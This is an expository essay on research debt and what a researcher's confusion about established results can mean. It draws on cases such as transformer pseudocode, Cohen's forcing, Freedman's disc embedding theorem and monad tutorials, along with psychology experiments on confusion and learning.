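# Research debt and what a researcher's confusion about known results reveals

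## What research debt is, and three things a researcher's confusion can mean

Research debt is the extra work that builds up for researchers when nobody has explained, organised or notated results well enough for others to use easily. Olah and Carter (2017) set out the idea in *Research Debt*, an essay for Distill, an online journal devoted to clear explanations of machine learning. They borrowed it from technical debt, the programmers' term for the later trouble caused by writing software in a way that saves time now. Similarly, when a scientist publishes a result in whatever rough form it first took and moves on, every later reader has to do extra work to understand it.

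A researcher can read a paper that everyone in the field cites, read it again, and be able to repeat its conclusion, yet still not be able to say why the central step works. This confusion can mean three things. The researcher may need to study more, which is what most people in this position assume, often correctly. There may be no good explanation of the result, in which case the colleagues who cite it either worked it out alone or never did. Or the result may be flawed, and the researcher is stuck at the flaw.

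Sometimes a reader's confusion points to a real gap in the literature. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models, was five years old by 2022. Yet in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, Phuong and Hutter (2022) wrote that they knew of no published pseudocode for it, meaning a compact description of an algorithm's steps written for people to read. Neither was a beginner; both worked at the AI company DeepMind. Their paper opens with a story about an author who proudly sent a well-written paper to a famous complexity theorist, who replied that he could find no theorem in it and had no idea what it was about. Phuong and Hutter write that they feel the same way when they browse deep learning papers. Their own pseudocode for a GPT-style transformer, covering both training and use, took under 50 lines, while working source code for such a system can run to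 thousands.

### Four forms of debt

Olah and Carter list four forms of research debt. The simplest is poor exposition, where an important idea has no good explanation and each reader has to struggle to understand it. The transformer literature had this problem especially badly, because most new models are small variations on old ones. Phuong and Hutter argue that citing the original model and describing the change is enough only if the paper describes the change precisely, somebody has described the original precisely, and the paper cites that description. They found that most papers fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Some are more than a hundred pages long but describe the model itself in a few lines of informal prose.

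Undigested ideas are a different problem. Most ideas start out rough and become much easier to understand once people find the right analogies and ways of thinking about them. A community digests a result by understanding it, simplifying it and integrating it with its other knowledge. An idea can be in textbooks for decades without being digested. Lucy Keer, who wrote a thesis in physics, gives an example in the comments to *Research debt, double distilled* (2017). Keer writes that the mathematics physicists learn for their work is often beautiful, but that courses mostly teach it as a collection of arbitrary tricks. Keer thinks students could learn much of it earlier and in a better form, and points to a short book that teaches differential forms, usually left for later, to second-year engineering students.

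Bad abstractions and notation also create research debt. A field tends to keep the first formalism it develops, good or not. Physicists fixed the sign of electric charge before anyone had discovered the electron, which is why an object with extra electrons is negative. The usual convention in the transformer literature is to multiply a row vector by a matrix, while mathematicians more commonly multiply a matrix by a column vector. Phuong and Hutter follow the mathematicians, so they had to transpose every matrix. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) collects ways of building particular algorithms into a transformer by hand. The key results on this subject were spread across many publications, each with its own notation and assumptions about the architecture. A reader who wants to combine two of those results has to translate them first.

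The last form of research debt is noise, where so much work appears that nobody can filter it. Olah and Carter think this is the main way experts, as opposed to students, experience the debt. One response is to have an AI do the reading. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes doing this, but reports finding no good systematic way to gather the relevant forum posts.

Olah and Carter worry most that all this looks normal. People see mediocre explanations everywhere and assume no one could do better, and they treat an excellent one as a miracle. If that is right, confused readers have little reason to suspect the explanation and will tend to blame themselves even when the explanation is at fault.

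### Who does the work of understanding

The four forms rest on what Olah and Carter call interpretive labour, the effort it takes to get an idea across. The explainer, the reader or both can do this work. The phrase comes from the anthropologist David Graeber, who used it for the effort people put into understanding and following bureaucratic rules (*From Model Performance to Claim*, 2024). Officials find their own rules straightforward, but the person filling in the form has to work them out without help. Similarly, an author may find a paper clear when its reader does not. Some of the reader's labour is unavoidable, though. A teacher who brings a machine-learning tool into a classroom needs to know things about pupils and teaching that no machine-learning scientist could have put in the paper.

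Olah and Carter turn this trade-off into a small cost model. Take a group of N people who all want to understand one another's work. Each explains one idea, which costs a hours, and each spends b hours on understanding each of the other N − 1 ideas. Every member then pays

a + b(N − 1) hours.

The effort of explaining appears once in this sum, while the total effort of understanding grows with the size of the group. Extra work on an explanation raises a and lowers b. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a quick write-up takes its author 10 hours and each reader 4, while a careful one takes its author 40 hours and each reader 2.

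| People in the group | Hours per person, quick write-ups | Hours per person, careful write-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 | 58 |
| 16 | 70 | 70 |
| 50 | 206 | 138 |
| 100 | 406 | 238 |

In the group of 50, each person spends 10 + 4 × 49 = 206 hours with the quick style and 40 + 2 × 49 = 138 hours with the careful style. Careful writing takes each author 30 more hours but saves them 2 hours on each idea they read, so the two styles take equal time when each person reads 15 others, in a group of 16, and quick write-ups take less time in smaller groups.

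The formula also implies a limit on how large a field can get before its members can't keep up with each other's work. If nobody can spare more than 200 hours, quick writers can keep up with a group of 48 and careful writers with a group of 81. In larger groups people specialise, which Olah and Carter describe as a defence mechanism.

But specialisation also weakens the argument. The saving is multiplied by the number of people who read a given explanation, which is N − 1 only if everybody reads everybody. Suppose each person in the group of 50 follows just ten others. Each person now spends 50 hours with quick write-ups and 60 with careful ones, so the extra effort is a net loss. The case for better explanation is therefore strong for results that many people need and weak for the ordinary paper with a handful of serious readers. (Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so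 saving each of them one second saves about 28 hours in total.) In Olah and Carter's defence, a count of hours leaves out part of the harm specialisation does, because people who no longer read each other also stop building on each other's work, and the field fragments.

In the table, everyone changes habits together. If only one person in the group of 50 writes carefully, the group still saves time overall, because the other 49 save 98 hours between them, but the writer's own total rises from 206 hours to 236. This fits Olah and Carter's account of why researchers explain so little. They grant that some people want their work to look difficult, but in their experience most good researchers don't; it isn't worth their while to divert energy from getting new results.

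The remedy for research debt is distillation, which means reworking an existing result until it is easier to understand. (In machine learning, the word also has an unrelated meaning, training one model on another's outputs.) A distiller is someone whose main research contribution is this kind of work. Olah and Carter argue that a good explanation often transforms an idea rather than just polishing it, and that this refining can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. They therefore doubt that non-experts could do it, or that one textbook author could do it for a whole field.

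If they are right about the effort, the example's estimate of 40 hours was too low. At 200 hours per explanation, with readers still needing 2 hours each, the break-even group grows from 16 people to 96. This is a reason to distil selectively, starting with the results that the most people need and the fewest can follow. To find those results, somebody has to notice where readers get stuck and why.

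### Three causes of the same confusion

A reader who is stuck may have a *personal gap*, which means that an adequate explanation exists but the reader has not found or absorbed it. The reader needs to study, which may mean reading another textbook, learning a missing prerequisite or spending an hour with a colleague, and nobody else needs to do anything.

In an *exposition gap*, the result is sound but no adequate public explanation exists. A determined reader can still come to understand it through study, but the next reader has to repeat all the same work. Someone needs to write the missing explanation. The mathematician Timothy Chow calls a known subject in this condition an open exposition problem.

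A *knowledge gap* is a confusion that arises because the result is wrong, incomplete or less general than people believe. Resolving it takes new research, even if that research produces only a correction or a narrower theorem. More reading will not resolve it, and a clear, attractive explanation of the result could spread the mistake.

A personal gap, an exposition gap and a knowledge gap can feel exactly alike. In each case, the reader gets to a certain line and cannot see why it follows, so the feeling alone doesn't identify the cause. A researcher who mistakes a personal gap for an exposition gap writes another tutorial on a subject that already has many. One who mistakes a knowledge gap for a personal gap may spend months trying to understand something that isn't true.

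The missing pseudocode was a fairly clear example of an exposition gap. Transformers worked, and the source code was available to anyone willing to dig through it. Phuong and Hutter had also looked at what others had written. They praise one blog post as a great explanation and credit another paper with describing the attention mechanism, the transformer's main component, precisely enough to prove things about it, but neither gave pseudocode.

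Phuong and Hutter acknowledge, however, that the existing papers may have been detailed enough for practitioners, and they mention, with some exasperation, that people asked them whether anyone needed pseudocode at all. Theoreticians did, because they wanted statements exact enough to reason from. So whether a paper leaves an exposition gap depends on who is reading it and for what purpose.

The word "public" in the definition also matters. Olah and Carter observe that some people often have a much more developed version of an idea than anyone has shared, partly because journals would not take it. A reader who can talk to such a person can clear up the confusion in a short conversation, but the gap remains for everyone else.

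Those same experts may never suspect that there is anything to write. Keer describes how an intuition suddenly seems obvious or boring once you have it, and you start to think that maybe everyone else already secretly knows it and "I'm the sole idiot". Explaining it then feels unpleasant, so the explanation doesn't get written. In effect, someone who has just got past an exposition gap decides that it was only a personal one.

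Exposition and knowledge overlap. Olah and Carter hold that when we can't explain an idea well, we often don't understand it as well as we could. Writing an explanation can therefore reveal a problem nobody was looking for. Phuong and Hutter cite a neural-network project in which converting source code into pseudocode exposed errors in the implementation.

### Why the question is pressing in AI alignment

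The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes alignment research as the search for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, without damaging side effects and with people still able to oversee and control them. The field is young. According to *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), its researchers share ideas across many media to move quickly, which makes the field hard for newcomers to understand. Much of the work appears as posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site that opened in 2018. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* reports that the site had about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments roughly three years later. Companies also post informally. OpenAI's *Hello World* describes the company's alignment blog as a lab notebook for ideas too early, too narrow or too fast-moving for a full paper.

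Established venues have not suited the field well. *An alignment journal features and policies*, by the founders of a new journal, says that traditional journals are slow and often don't know the alignment literature, and that machine-learning conferences favour short-term gains in what systems can do over conceptual understanding. Forums are fast, but only the most popular posts reliably get deep expert review. The new journal opened for submissions in October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, in *The Alignment Journal*). The field does have textbooks. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) based test questions on the ten chapters of Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), as well as on 135 blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts, which are closer to what people in the field read.

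All this makes a newcomer's confusion unusually hard to interpret. In a subject with standard textbooks, a reader can check a few of them and learn fairly quickly whether a good explanation exists. In alignment, the explanation may be in a comment thread from years ago, or only in somebody's head. The *Alignment Research Field Guide*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, tells newcomers not to wait until they have read everything. It advises them to list what confuses them, start working on whatever seems most interesting, and return to the literature when the question requires it. That is good advice if many of those confusions mark something unexplained or unsolved, but if most are gaps in the newcomer's own knowledge, newcomers will spend a lot of time rediscovering what old posts already say.

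## The case that confusion reveals a missing explanation

A proof can be correct, famous and decades old, and still baffle most mathematicians who try to learn it. Chow (2007), in *A beginner's guide to forcing*, called such cases open exposition problems, by analogy with open research problems. Chow considers one solved when every step is motivated and clear and, ideally, students feel that they could have found the results themselves.

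Chow's example is forcing, a technique that Paul Cohen introduced in 1963 and set theorists now use constantly. Chow wrote that it was still "totally mysterious" to the vast majority of mathematicians, even those who know a little logic. A well-regarded book on the winners of the Fields Medal explains the work of almost all of them but barely covers forcing.

Chow's argument is about most mathematicians, not one person who failed to understand forcing. A single mathematician who can't follow it may just need to study more, but that explanation is less plausible for most of a profession, more than forty years on, with numerous correct textbooks available. Many of those mathematicians have presumably never tried to learn forcing, which weakens the point a little, but Chow adds that it is notoriously difficult for the beginners who do try.

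### What forcing does, and what the textbooks leave out

Cohen invented forcing to settle a question about the sizes of infinite sets. Two sets have the same size if you can pair off their members with none left over. In the 1870s Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers (the points on a line) than whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis says that no set has a size in between. Kurt Gödel showed around 1940 that the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) cannot disprove this hypothesis, and Cohen showed that they cannot prove it either. Both results assume that the axioms don't contradict one another.

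A model of some axioms is a structure that satisfies them. Finding one model in which a statement is false is enough to show that the axioms do not imply it. Cohen needed a model of ZFC that contained a set of intermediate size, and he got it by enlarging a model he already had.

Chow compares forcing to adding a new element to a ring, which most mathematics students have seen. A ring is a collection of things that you can add and multiply, such as the integers. You can extend a ring R to a larger ring, R[X], by adding a new element X and everything that addition and multiplication can make from X and the old elements, such as X² + 3. Similarly, forcing extends a model M to a larger model, M[U], by adding a new set U and everything that set theory can construct from U and the sets in M.

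Cohen can add new sets of whole numbers to M because M can be countable, which means that someone outside M could list all its sets as first, second, third and so on. By Cantor's theorem, no such list can include every set of whole numbers, so M lacks most of them. Mathematicians label the infinite sizes in order as ℵ₀ (the size of the whole numbers), ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. There are as many real numbers as sets of whole numbers. If the larger model has at least ℵ₂ of these sets, then ℵ₁ lies strictly between the size of the whole numbers and the size of the real numbers, and the continuum hypothesis is false in that model.

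Adding an arbitrary new set to the model M can produce a structure that no longer satisfies the axioms. This can happen if the set encodes information about the size of M, for example. Cohen avoided this problem by adding a *generic* set, one that carries no special information about M.

A simple case illustrates the definition. A set of whole numbers can be written as an infinite string of 0s and 1s, with a 1 in the place of each number that belongs to the set. A collection of finite strings is dense if you can extend every finite string to one in the collection. An infinite string is generic over M if, for every dense collection in M, some opening stretch of the string belongs to that collection. For any infinite string f in M, the finite strings that disagree with f somewhere form a dense collection, because you can always add a digit that disagrees. The generic string therefore differs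 from every infinite string in M, so it is not in M.

A reader can check each of these steps without knowing why anyone would think of them. Chow grants that the textbooks let readers verify the basic theorems and even start using forcing in their own proofs fairly quickly. But every treatment Chow knew left the impression that only a genius could have discovered forcing. Chow's own guide has the same problem. In its last pages, Chow names genericity as the weakest part because the definition seems to come out of nowhere.

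Batzoglou (2022), in *Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis*, recalls being in this position. As a student intern at MIT in 1993, Batzoglou had to understand Cohen's proof as a step towards having a machine verify it, and read much of it line by line without "getting" it. Batzoglou attributes this to expositions that usually define genericity at the start and make its purpose clear only much later. The 2022 paper therefore first explains why the axioms have to carry over from the old model to the new one, and then introduces genericity as the natural way to achieve this. This is better evidence of an exposition gap than confusion alone, because Batzoglou can identify what was missing and supply it.

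### Has anyone solved the problem since?

In August 2020, Chow was still looking for a motivated account of forcing. He wrote to a mailing list that the machinery seems to most mathematicians an inordinately complicated way to make a structure slightly larger. Aaronson, a computer scientist, had wanted since adolescence to learn the proof of the continuum hypothesis's independence. In *The Complete Idiot's Guide to the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (2020), he reported finding barely any attempts to explain forcing to people who weren't set theorists.

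Other evidence suggests that the problem is closer to solved. Batzoglou takes up Chow's challenge but also says that many excellent expositions exist, mostly for specialists and committed students. He reports that reading Nik Weaver's short book *Forcing for Mathematicians* (2014) a couple of times "made everything clear". *What's difficult about forcing?*, an introduction written from the learner's side, argues that forcing is not substantially harder than the other main theorems in graduate textbooks, and is notorious because it introduces many unfamiliar ideas at once. It also recommends Chow's guide as an excellent source of intuition. If that is right, most mathematicians who find forcing mysterious today have a gap in their own knowledge.

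Some category theorists, who study mathematical structures through the maps between them, think they have had the answer for decades. They work with toposes, a broad class of mathematical universes that includes the ordinary universe of sets. When announcing the guide in 2007, Chow had asked whether an approach through toposes would motivate the idea of "generic" well. Bell (2020), in *Is forcing forded upon us?*, replied to the later message that Cohen's rules are the usual rules for interpreting statements in certain toposes, which makes forcing "entirely natural". In an online thread started by the user zskoda (2012), Mike Shulman wrote that people trying to improve the traditional account were "putting lipstick on a pig", but also admitted to not really understanding part of that account. Each group has an explanation that suits its own members, and a mathematician who knows neither set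 theory nor toposes has to learn one of them first.

There may also be no way to make forcing easy. Karagila (2014), in *Forcing. This Has To Stop*, objects to explaining its mechanics by comparison with enlarged number systems, because listeners get lost when the comparison breaks down. Karagila describes a prominent set theorist who tried the comparison on a very smart mathematician from another field. The mathematician seemed to follow until the phrase "a formula in the language of forcing", then looked lost. Karagila suggests that forcing may not be like anything simpler, in which case the honest course is to start with the logic. The set theorist Joel David Hamkins disagreed in the comments, saying that the comparison works very well as an introduction for people who would otherwise be completely mystified.

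Much of this disagreement arises because Chow's standard is so high. Few theorems have an explanation that makes readers feel they could have found the result, so by that standard much of mathematics is an open exposition problem. An exposition gap is the absence of an *adequate* explanation, and an adequate explanation can fall well short of Chow's ideal.

The case for an exposition gap in this weaker sense was better in 2007 than it is now. In *A Cheerful Introduction to Forcing and the Continuum Hypothesis*, which grew out of a talk for Berkeley graduate students, Easwaran (2007) independently made much the same complaint as Chow. Every exposition Easwaran had seen either assumed a fair bit of set theory or left out how the method works. Even then, it was hard to be sure what existed. Nine days after announcing the guide, Chow (2007) used *Other expositions of forcing* to list related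 work that had since come to light. It included a 1960s expository article by the logician Dana Scott, which most people on the mailing list would have known but Chow had not. The published guide calls Scott's article a classic written for non-specialists.

### Understanding that stays out of the papers

Chow and Aaronson both got past their confusion partly by asking people. In his guide, Chow thanks two experts for their patient answers to "dumb questions". Aaronson emailed Chow, and when neither of them knew the answer, they asked specialists such as Robert Solovay, who had helped develop forcing in the 1960s. Those specialists evidently knew things that two determined readers had not learned from the books.

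William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of the twentieth century, thought that mathematics generally works this way. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he argued that much of the understanding of mathematics is in the minds of the people working on a topic and in the contacts between them. Two specialists in the same subfield can often pass on a new proof in minutes. A talk on it to others in the subfield takes an hour, and the written version may be a paper of 15 or 20 pages that takes them hours or days to read. In conversation, people gesture, draw and notice when the other person is lost. A paper's author has to translate the ideas into symbols and logic, and the reader has to translate them back.

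Early in his career, Thurston proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject. Thurston thought this was partly because his papers relied on background that few readers shared, which made the subject hard for newcomers to enter. In later work he put much more effort into giving other people the ideas and tools they would need. He continued to value shared understanding for the rest of his life. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes his 2010 online post: "Mathematics only exists in a living community of mathematicians that spreads understanding".

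Thurston had a stake in the argument, though, because his essay was a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised mathematicians for announcing results without complete proofs and had used his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), Thurston never fully published the proof, and people who quote the essay often forget that he was defending himself. Jaffe and Quinn answered in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that Thurston had found real weaknesses in how mathematicians communicate, but had steered the discussion away from the need to get proofs into the written record. The two sides disagree about how much rigour to demand and when, but both describe papers that leave out something insiders have, so an outsider with only the paper faces much the same problem in either case.

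*Research Debt* lists both Thurston's essay and Chow's guide among its references, and it extends Thurston's point to research in general by remarking that the best version of an idea often stays private. If this is common, a newcomer's confusion is informative because the newcomer hasn't heard the private explanations. Someone who has spent years among specialists can no longer easily tell which parts of their understanding came from the literature and which came from informal conversation.

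### Why a newcomer may notice what experts miss

Psychologists call this difficulty the curse of knowledge. Once you know something, it is hard to imagine not knowing it, and so hard to judge what other people will understand. The best-known demonstration is an experiment from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral thesis at Stanford University. Participants called tappers each chose a song from a list of 25 well-known ones, such as "Happy Birthday to You", and tapped its rhythm on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads, and they expected the listeners, who heard only the taps, to succeed about half the time. The listeners named 3 songs out of 120, according to a University of Arizona teaching page.

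Aaronson describes the same thing happening with mathematics. The better he learns a topic, the more completely he forgets what first confused him, and the worse he gets at explaining it to beginners. For example, from about the age of 16 he assumed that Cohen's proof about the continuum hypothesis worked by inserting strange new sets of intermediate size. Cohen actually adds more real numbers, and the old ones then make up the set of intermediate size. An expert might never think to warn a student about this mistake. But it looks more like a personal gap than an exposition gap, because Chow's guide already described the construction correctly, and Aaronson's mistake disappeared the summer he read the literature.

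The tapping game exaggerates in one respect. Tappers could not get the melody across even if they understood the listener's problem, whereas an expert who realises that readers are lost can add a paragraph. *Illusions of understanding*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes a later experiment that used speech. Chinese speakers tried to make clear which of several meanings they intended by an ambiguous phrase. Listeners picked the right meaning 44% of the time, against 25% by chance. The speakers thought they had been understood 70% of the time, and the listeners believed they had understood 85% of the time.

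If readers of research are like those listeners, many will finish a poor explanation believing they understood it, and nobody will complain. A well-known set of experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) also suggests this. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their design. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from shallow to deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how each one works. They then answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

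People rated their understanding of a topic lower after trying to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for causal mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies have found it in experts as well as novices.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does. In ordinary English, "How does this work?" can mean either. This explanation fits research fairly well. Chow notes that one can treat forcing as a black box that turns a question about infinite sets into a more ordinary problem in combinatorics. Someone who has often done this successfully could easily believe they know why the method works.

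None of these experiments involved theorems or research papers, so applying them to a scientific field takes some guesswork. They mainly help the newcomer answer the objection that if the explanation were really missing, somebody would have said so by now. The experts may be unable to see the gap, and some other readers may wrongly think they have understood. But the same biases would be at work even if the explanation were good, so they give the newcomer no reason to think it is inadequate.

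### A proof that was at risk of being lost

Positive evidence can come from what happens when somebody writes the explanation. In 1981 Michael Freedman proved the disc embedding theorem, which is about surfaces inside four-dimensional spaces. A flat disc that is allowed to bend in such a space will generally cross itself at isolated points. In five or more dimensions a slight nudge removes the crossings, but in four it doesn't. Freedman showed that, under certain conditions, you can still replace the disc with one that never crosses itself, using a construction with infinitely many stages. The theorem led to a proof of the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns which spaces are spheres, and Freedman won a Fields Medal in 1986.

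Mathematicians accepted the theorem and built on it, but very few could have explained the proof. Freedman's 1982 paper was extremely hard to follow without help from someone who already understood it. A 1990 book by Freedman and Frank Quinn extended the theory but didn't make the proof easy to learn. As the people who had learned it in the 1980s grew older, there was a real risk that nobody would be left to teach it.

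In 2013 Freedman went through the proof again in a series of lectures, which a group in Bonn followed by video. The notes eventually became *The Disc Embedding Theorem* (2021), a book of nearly 500 pages edited by Stefan Behrens, Boldizsár Kalmár, Min Hoon Kim, Mark Powell and Arunima Ray. Several contributors were early in their careers. They had learned the proof largely from the few people who knew it, and they wrote down the explanations they had needed while learning it.

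This is a very clear example of an exposition gap. The theorem was sound and the paper was public, but readers got stuck until somebody gave a better explanation. Producing that explanation took eight years, from the lectures to the book, and depended on Freedman and others still being there to answer questions.

These gaps in explanation are much easier to see in hindsight. A student stuck on Freedman's paper in 2000 could not have told from confusion alone whether the cause was the writing, an error in the proof or their own lack of background in topology. Forcing and the disc embedding theorem are also well known partly because good explanations of them were so hard to find. Nobody publishes a paper about blaming the literature and then finding a good explanation in the next textbook. Confusion can therefore reveal a gap in exposition, sometimes a large one, but these cases cannot show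 how often it does without a count of the unrecorded ones.

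## The case that confusion reveals only what the reader has not learned

A sceptic would start with the many unrecorded cases of people confused by material that already has good explanations. *Confusion*, a review by D'Mello and Graesser (2014), describes a study of 50 hours of sessions with expert human tutors, in which confusion made up a third of all the emotions the researchers recorded. Each of these students had a skilled explainer, so their confusion is poor evidence that nobody could explain the material.

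Psychologists who need confused people for an experiment usually recruit beginners rather than look for a badly explained subject. For *Puzzle-Solving Activity as an Indicator of Epistemic Confusion*, researchers gave people Lights Out, a 1990s electronic puzzle game that teachers have used to illustrate Gaussian elimination, a technique found in any introductory linear algebra textbook. None of the participants knew the game, and they knew little about the technique. D'Mello and Graesser also describe an experiment in which readers found unfamiliar poems interesting if they had received the necessary background and confusing if they hadn't.

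If this is typical, the list of confusions that MIRI advises newcomers to write is mostly a reading list.

But a base rate is an average over all readers, most of whom are beginners. It is lower for readers who have the prerequisites and have searched for an explanation, as Phuong and Hutter had, because the two most common causes of confusion are then less likely. The sceptic's evidence also comes from games, poems and tutoring sessions, where somebody already had the explanation, so it doesn't show how often a research literature lacks one.

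This reply relies on readers judging how well prepared they are, which people do badly. *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning* (Lehman, 2014) cites extensive research in which people's ratings of their own comprehension correlated very poorly with their performance. Readers can also overestimate how well they have searched. Chow, for example, had missed Dana Scott's article on forcing. Asking a specialist is therefore a better check than more searching.

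### The monad tutorial fallacy

A reader who finds an explanation and finally understands the subject may want to save everyone else the trouble. The programmer Brent Yorgey argued in 2009 that such attempts often go wrong. His example was the monad, a notoriously confusing concept in the programming language Haskell.

A monad is a standard way of chaining together functions that do something besides return a plain value. Cook (2014) describes an example from a blog post by Dan Piponi, in which a programmer wants each function to keep a log. To fill in the details, suppose "halve" turns 12 into 6 and adds the note "halved 12". The next function, "add one", can't accept a number with a note attached, so the programmer writes connecting code that takes out the 6, passes it to "add one" and joins the new note to the old one. The result is 7, with both notes.

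Other functions can fail, as division does when the divisor is zero. Their connecting code passes on the answer if there is one and otherwise stops. Functions that return several possible answers need a third version, which tries each answer in turn and collects the results. All three versions follow one pattern. A monad is that pattern together with a way of turning a plain value into, say, a value with an empty log, and a few rules about how the parts behave. Someone who has written all three versions may well notice the pattern unaided, while someone who hasn't will find the definition very abstract.

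Yorgey invented a programmer called Joe, who struggles with details like these for a week. Joe finally understands monads, and pictures them as burritos. They now seem so simple that he thinks the burrito analogy was what he had been missing. He publishes a tutorial called "Monads are Burritos" and leaves out the technical details because they might scare people. But his readers haven't worked through those details, so the analogy doesn't help them understand monads, and they later have to unlearn it. Yorgey called this mistake the *monad tutorial fallacy*. The author forgets how much of the intuition came from working through the details, and credits the analogy he thought of last.

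The burrito picture is also wrong. As *Monads are not like burritos* (Yorgey, 2025) explains, it suggests that every monadic value contains an ordinary value you can unwrap, but many don't. In Haskell, an instruction to read a line of text from the keyboard is a monadic value, but there is no text inside it. In the logging example, merging two layers means joining two logs into one, not peeling off a tortilla.

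If Joe's mistake is common, there should be many tutorials, each by a sincere author who thinks the others missed the key idea, and most of them should help few people. There are certainly many tutorials. HaskellWiki's *Monad tutorials timeline* goes back to 1992, and in 2008 Willison posted a joke that people who try to learn Haskell either give up because of monads or write tutorials about them. Yorgey chose the burrito analogy as a parody, and others extended the joke with a webcomic and a mock academic paper, but Yorgey has recently seen people treat it as a real explanation.

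The number of tutorials doesn't measure how many readers they helped, though, and nobody seems to have counted. Yorgey thinks the tutorials have improved significantly since 2009. After teaching an introductory Haskell course, Yorgey (2012) advised teachers to keep sending students back to the definition while giving them many examples. Piponi's post, "You Could Have Invented Monads!", does something similar by starting from the log, and its title is very close to the standard that Chow set for explaining forcing. So the fallacy is a good argument against publishing the analogy without the examples, but a much weaker one against publishing explanations at all.

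Joe could also have caught the problem before publishing by giving the draft to three programmers who didn't know what a monad was and asking them to write the connecting code for functions that can fail. If they couldn't do it, the tutorial didn't work. Asking them whether the tutorial was clear would have been less useful. D'Mello and Graesser report that learners in their experiments were reluctant to admit they were confused, although their answers to follow-up questions revealed it. The choice of test readers also matters, because programmers who already understand monads may enjoy the burrito analogy and recommend it.

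### Does struggling help people learn?

If Joe learned because he struggled for a week, an explanation that spares readers the struggle may also prevent them from learning. D'Mello and Graesser cite a study of physics tutoring in which students rarely learned a concept unless they had first got stuck, whatever explanation the tutor gave. They suggest that less cohesive texts and lectures might sometimes be better than polished ones, though they would not deliberately confuse students who are already struggling.

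In *Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (2014), D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues tested the idea by deliberately confusing people. Students discussed the design of sample scientific studies with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student. One study compared people who took a diet pill with people who took nothing, when the second group should have taken a placebo. The characters could both be right about such a flaw, both be wrong, or disagree, with either one being right. The real student then had to decide.

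The contradictions confused some students, and those students learned substantially more than they did when the characters agreed on the right answer, including on tests that asked them to find flaws in very different studies. Students who weren't confused learned about as much either way.

Lehman and Graesser (2014), in *Impact of Agent Role on Confusion Induction and Learning*, repeated the experiment with 32 undergraduates and replaced the tutor with a second fellow student. Each undergraduate had one conversation of each kind, then tried to spot the flaws in new studies that closely resembled the ones they had discussed.

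| What the characters said | Flaws spotted after less confusing conversations | Flaws spotted after more confusing conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Both were right | 57% | 27% |
| Only the female character was right | 53% | 65% |
| Only the male character was right | 47% | 60% |
| Both were wrong | 50% | 22% |

Among the more confused cases, the disagreements more than doubled the success rate, from 27% to 60% or more. But students who heard the right answer and weren't confused by it spotted 57% of the flaws, so the confused students who heard disagreements did only slightly better than students who understood the explanation the first time. There was no significant gain on studies with a different structure. The samples were also small, with only 32 conversations in each row, split between two columns. The test for whether the effect of disagreement depended on confusion gave p = 0.067,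 just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. And since nobody assigned students to be more or less confused, the two columns may contain different kinds of student.

Lehman and Graesser came from the same research group as the original study. In *Not all confusion is productive* (2019), Sullins, Console and colleagues at Harding University tried other ways of causing confusion, using a physics video. They randomly assigned 178 students to a lecture or to one of three confusion methods, then excluded those whose attention wandered for more than 5% of the video, leaving 102. One group had to work out what was wrong with a physical scenario, such as a pair of joined strings with waves that didn't behave as they should. These students improved by 2.55 questions on a 13-question test, compared with 0.82 for the lecture group, a difference of 0.63 standard deviations. The other two methods,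 conceptual questions and a mathematical problem, did not do significantly better than the lecture. The researchers decided to compare the best method with the lecture after seeing the averages, and the test across all four groups was only marginal (p = 0.07, one-tailed), so the effect may be smaller than it appears.

Other results are just as mixed. *The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity* (Arcos, Hausman and Storm, 2023) compared telling people whether statements were true with having them guess first. Guessing helped them learn in only one of three experiments. It also took longer and made people more likely to believe false statements. *More confusion and frustration, better learning* (Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues, 2019) compared students who studied mathematical examples containing mistakes with students who solved ordinary problems. The first group showed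 more confusion and frustration, and did better on a delayed test. But within both groups, the students who showed more of these emotions scored lower. The faulty examples seem to have helped students learn, with confusion as a side effect.

Baker, Cloude and colleagues (2025) report in their review of this research, *The Confrustion Constellation*, that brief or resolved confusion tends to go with better learning and prolonged confusion with worse. That is a problem for defending obscure papers on these grounds. Students in the Harding trial got the answer after about four minutes, and those in Lehman and Graesser's experiment read an explanatory text before the final question. A researcher stuck on a paper may wait months and never get an answer. The experiments give some support to posing a problem before explaining it, which a good distillation can easily do, but not to leaving out the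 explanation.

### What a proof loses when someone polishes it

The mathematician Terence Tao makes a more specific case for difficulty in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (August 2026), where he argues that a proof can be too slickly written. When people write proofs, the parts they found hard tend to show it, through signs such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma (a smaller result on the way to the main one), a change of notation, or a paragraph the author has clearly rewritten several times. Tao calls this *natural friction*. It shows readers where to slow down, and it is one of the main ways a field passes on knowledge nobody has written down. If an author or an AI polishes every part equally, the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, and the text becomes "easy to read and hard to learn from".

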